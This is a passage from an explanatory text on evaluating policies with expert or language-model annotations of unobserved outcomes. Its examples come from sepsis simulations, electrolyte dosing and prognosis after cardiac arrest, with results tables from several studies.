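Here π(a) is the new policy's probability of taking action a, ε(a) is the expert's average error about that action, and δ(a) is the share of the weight on that action that comes from annotations instead of recorded outcomes. For an action that nobody has taken, δ is 1, so the expert's error counts in full.

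Suppose the manager guesses that the ramp succeeds 75% of the time. The estimate for the policy that uses the ramp on 30% of days is then 0.06 too low in case A and 0.135 too high in case B, the same case B error as under the robot's 75% model. Asking more people makes the estimate less variable, but it doesn't remove an error they all share.

Tang and Wiens tested their method on a simulator of patients with sepsis, in which returns ranged from −1 to 1. They generated the annotations by computer instead of collecting them from experts.

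| Annotations | Typical error in a policy's estimated value |
|---|---|
| None | 0.113 |
| Accurate, added as extra cases | 0.128 |
| Accurate, with the weights split | 0.013 |
| Predictions for the old policy instead of the new one, with the weights split | 0.070 |
| The same predictions after a statistical correction | 0.028 |

The fourth row shows the effect of a mistake that experts are likely to make. When treatment has many steps, the expert should predict what would happen if doctors followed the new policy from then on. Tang and Wiens accept that this may be impossible in practice, and that doctors are more likely to predict what would happen if care continued as usual. In this test, annotations with that mistake were still better than no annotations.

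That is not always true. *CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) shows that inaccurate annotations can make an estimate worse than having none. It recommends using annotations only to build a model of the rewards, then correcting that model with recorded outcomes, as in the doubly robust method described earlier. The resulting estimate is provably unbiased even if the experts are biased, as long as the analyst knows the old policy's probabilities and that policy sometimes took every action the new one might take. Another robot's trips on the ramp can therefore correct the manager's guess, but the guarantee doesn't apply if nobody has ever used the ramp.

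Because experts' time is expensive, *APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) asked language models, rather than experts, to predict a patient's potassium or sodium level after a different dose from the one the patient had received. A fixed formula then turned the level into a reward, which kept the question about dynamics separate from the question about values. The reward is 1 within the normal range and decreases outside it. If the upper limit for potassium is 5, a level of 7.5 still earns 0.61, although a level that high can stop the heart. A doctor could spot this flaw in the formula at a glance, but the predictions for untried doses are much harder to check, and the accuracy tests covered only doses that patients had received. The annotations improved most of the policy estimates, up to a point.

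### Prognosis after cardiac arrest

Many patients remain in a coma after doctors restart their hearts. If recovery seems hopeless, doctors and relatives may decide to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. The death appears to confirm the forecast, although nobody knows whether the patient would have recovered with continued treatment. The robot's log contains no data about the ramp, whereas these hospital records include deaths that seem to support the forecasts but can't be used to test them.

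Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked experts to estimate outcomes that nobody had observed. Of 2,391 patients at one American centre, 1,431 had died either after the withdrawal of life support or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The study also treated recovery as uncertain for patients who died from organ failure or another arrest, because doctors may have held back some treatments. Three or four experts reviewed each case, including brain scans and recordings of brain activity, and independently estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued. The 38 experts gave 4,381 estimates in 1,032 hours of work.

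The experts often disagreed about whether the chance was at least 1%, a threshold that clinicians had called relevant in an earlier survey. They all put it below 1% in 36.2% of cases, all put it at or above 1% in 15.9%, and were split in the remaining 47.9%. Elmer and colleagues warn that an average may be meaningless if experts reach their estimates from fundamentally different views. But the records alone are even less informative, since they imply only that between 26% and 86% of all the patients could have had a good outcome.

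Elmer and colleagues checked the experts in two ways. When experts reviewed 34 cases again at least a year later, their answers typically stayed the same, which shows consistency but not accuracy. The experts also reviewed 30 patients who had in fact recovered, without being told, and every estimate for them was above 25%. This second test was weak because it included no patients who had failed to recover despite continued treatment, so an expert who gave every patient the highest rating would have passed.

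The experts may also share the blind spot they were supposed to correct. They knew that the uncertain patients had died, and they had trained in a field where withdrawing treatment hides whether a patient would have recovered. Experts from the hospital that treated the patients gave lower estimates than the others.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, used these estimates to train prediction models. Their version of the data had 2,497 patients, of whom 1,068 had known outcomes and 1,429 had uncertain ones. Their neural network minimised its error on the known outcomes plus a penalty for disagreeing with the experts about the uncertain ones:

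$$\text{loss}=\text{loss}_{\text{known}}+\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(f(x_j)-\tilde p_j\big)^2$$

Here f(x_j) is the predicted chance of recovery for uncertain patient j, p̃_j is the experts' average estimate, n is the number of uncertain patients and λ sets the size of the penalty. The table compares versions of this network with models built from decision trees. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

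| Model and training data | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, uncertain outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Network, moderate expert penalty | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Network, strong expert penalty | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |
| Trees, known outcomes only | 0.871 | 0.120 | 0.405 |
| Trees, experts' averages added | 0.878 | 0.173 | 0.164 |
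| Trees, all uncertain patients counted as not recovering | 0.873 | 0.193 | 0.140 |

The first network's predictions for the uncertain patients differed from the experts' by an average of 41 percentage points, and the third's by only 5. A hospital that compared only the AUCs would miss this and think the three networks were equally good. But the two networks with an expert penalty predicted known outcomes poorly. About 68% of the patients with known outcomes recovered, so a model that predicted 68% for everyone would have a Brier score of 0.218, and both networks scored worse than that. They also gave extra weight to known poor outcomes, so the experts' estimates weren't the only cause.

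Shen and colleagues stress that a model can agree with the experts and still be wrong. The last two rows of the table support this warning. The tree model that counted every uncertain patient as a non-recovery came closer to the experts than the one trained on the experts' own averages. Most of the experts' estimates were close to zero, so a model can score well on this measure just by making low predictions.

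The experts are probably right that the first network is too optimistic. Doctors tend to continue treatment for patients who show better signs, and the experts saw brain scans and other evidence that the network did not use. How far its predictions should fall is much less certain. Hospitals where law or custom prevents withdrawing life support could provide real outcomes for similar patients, but Elmer and colleagues caution that doctors there may still treat patients less intensively if they expect treatment to fail.
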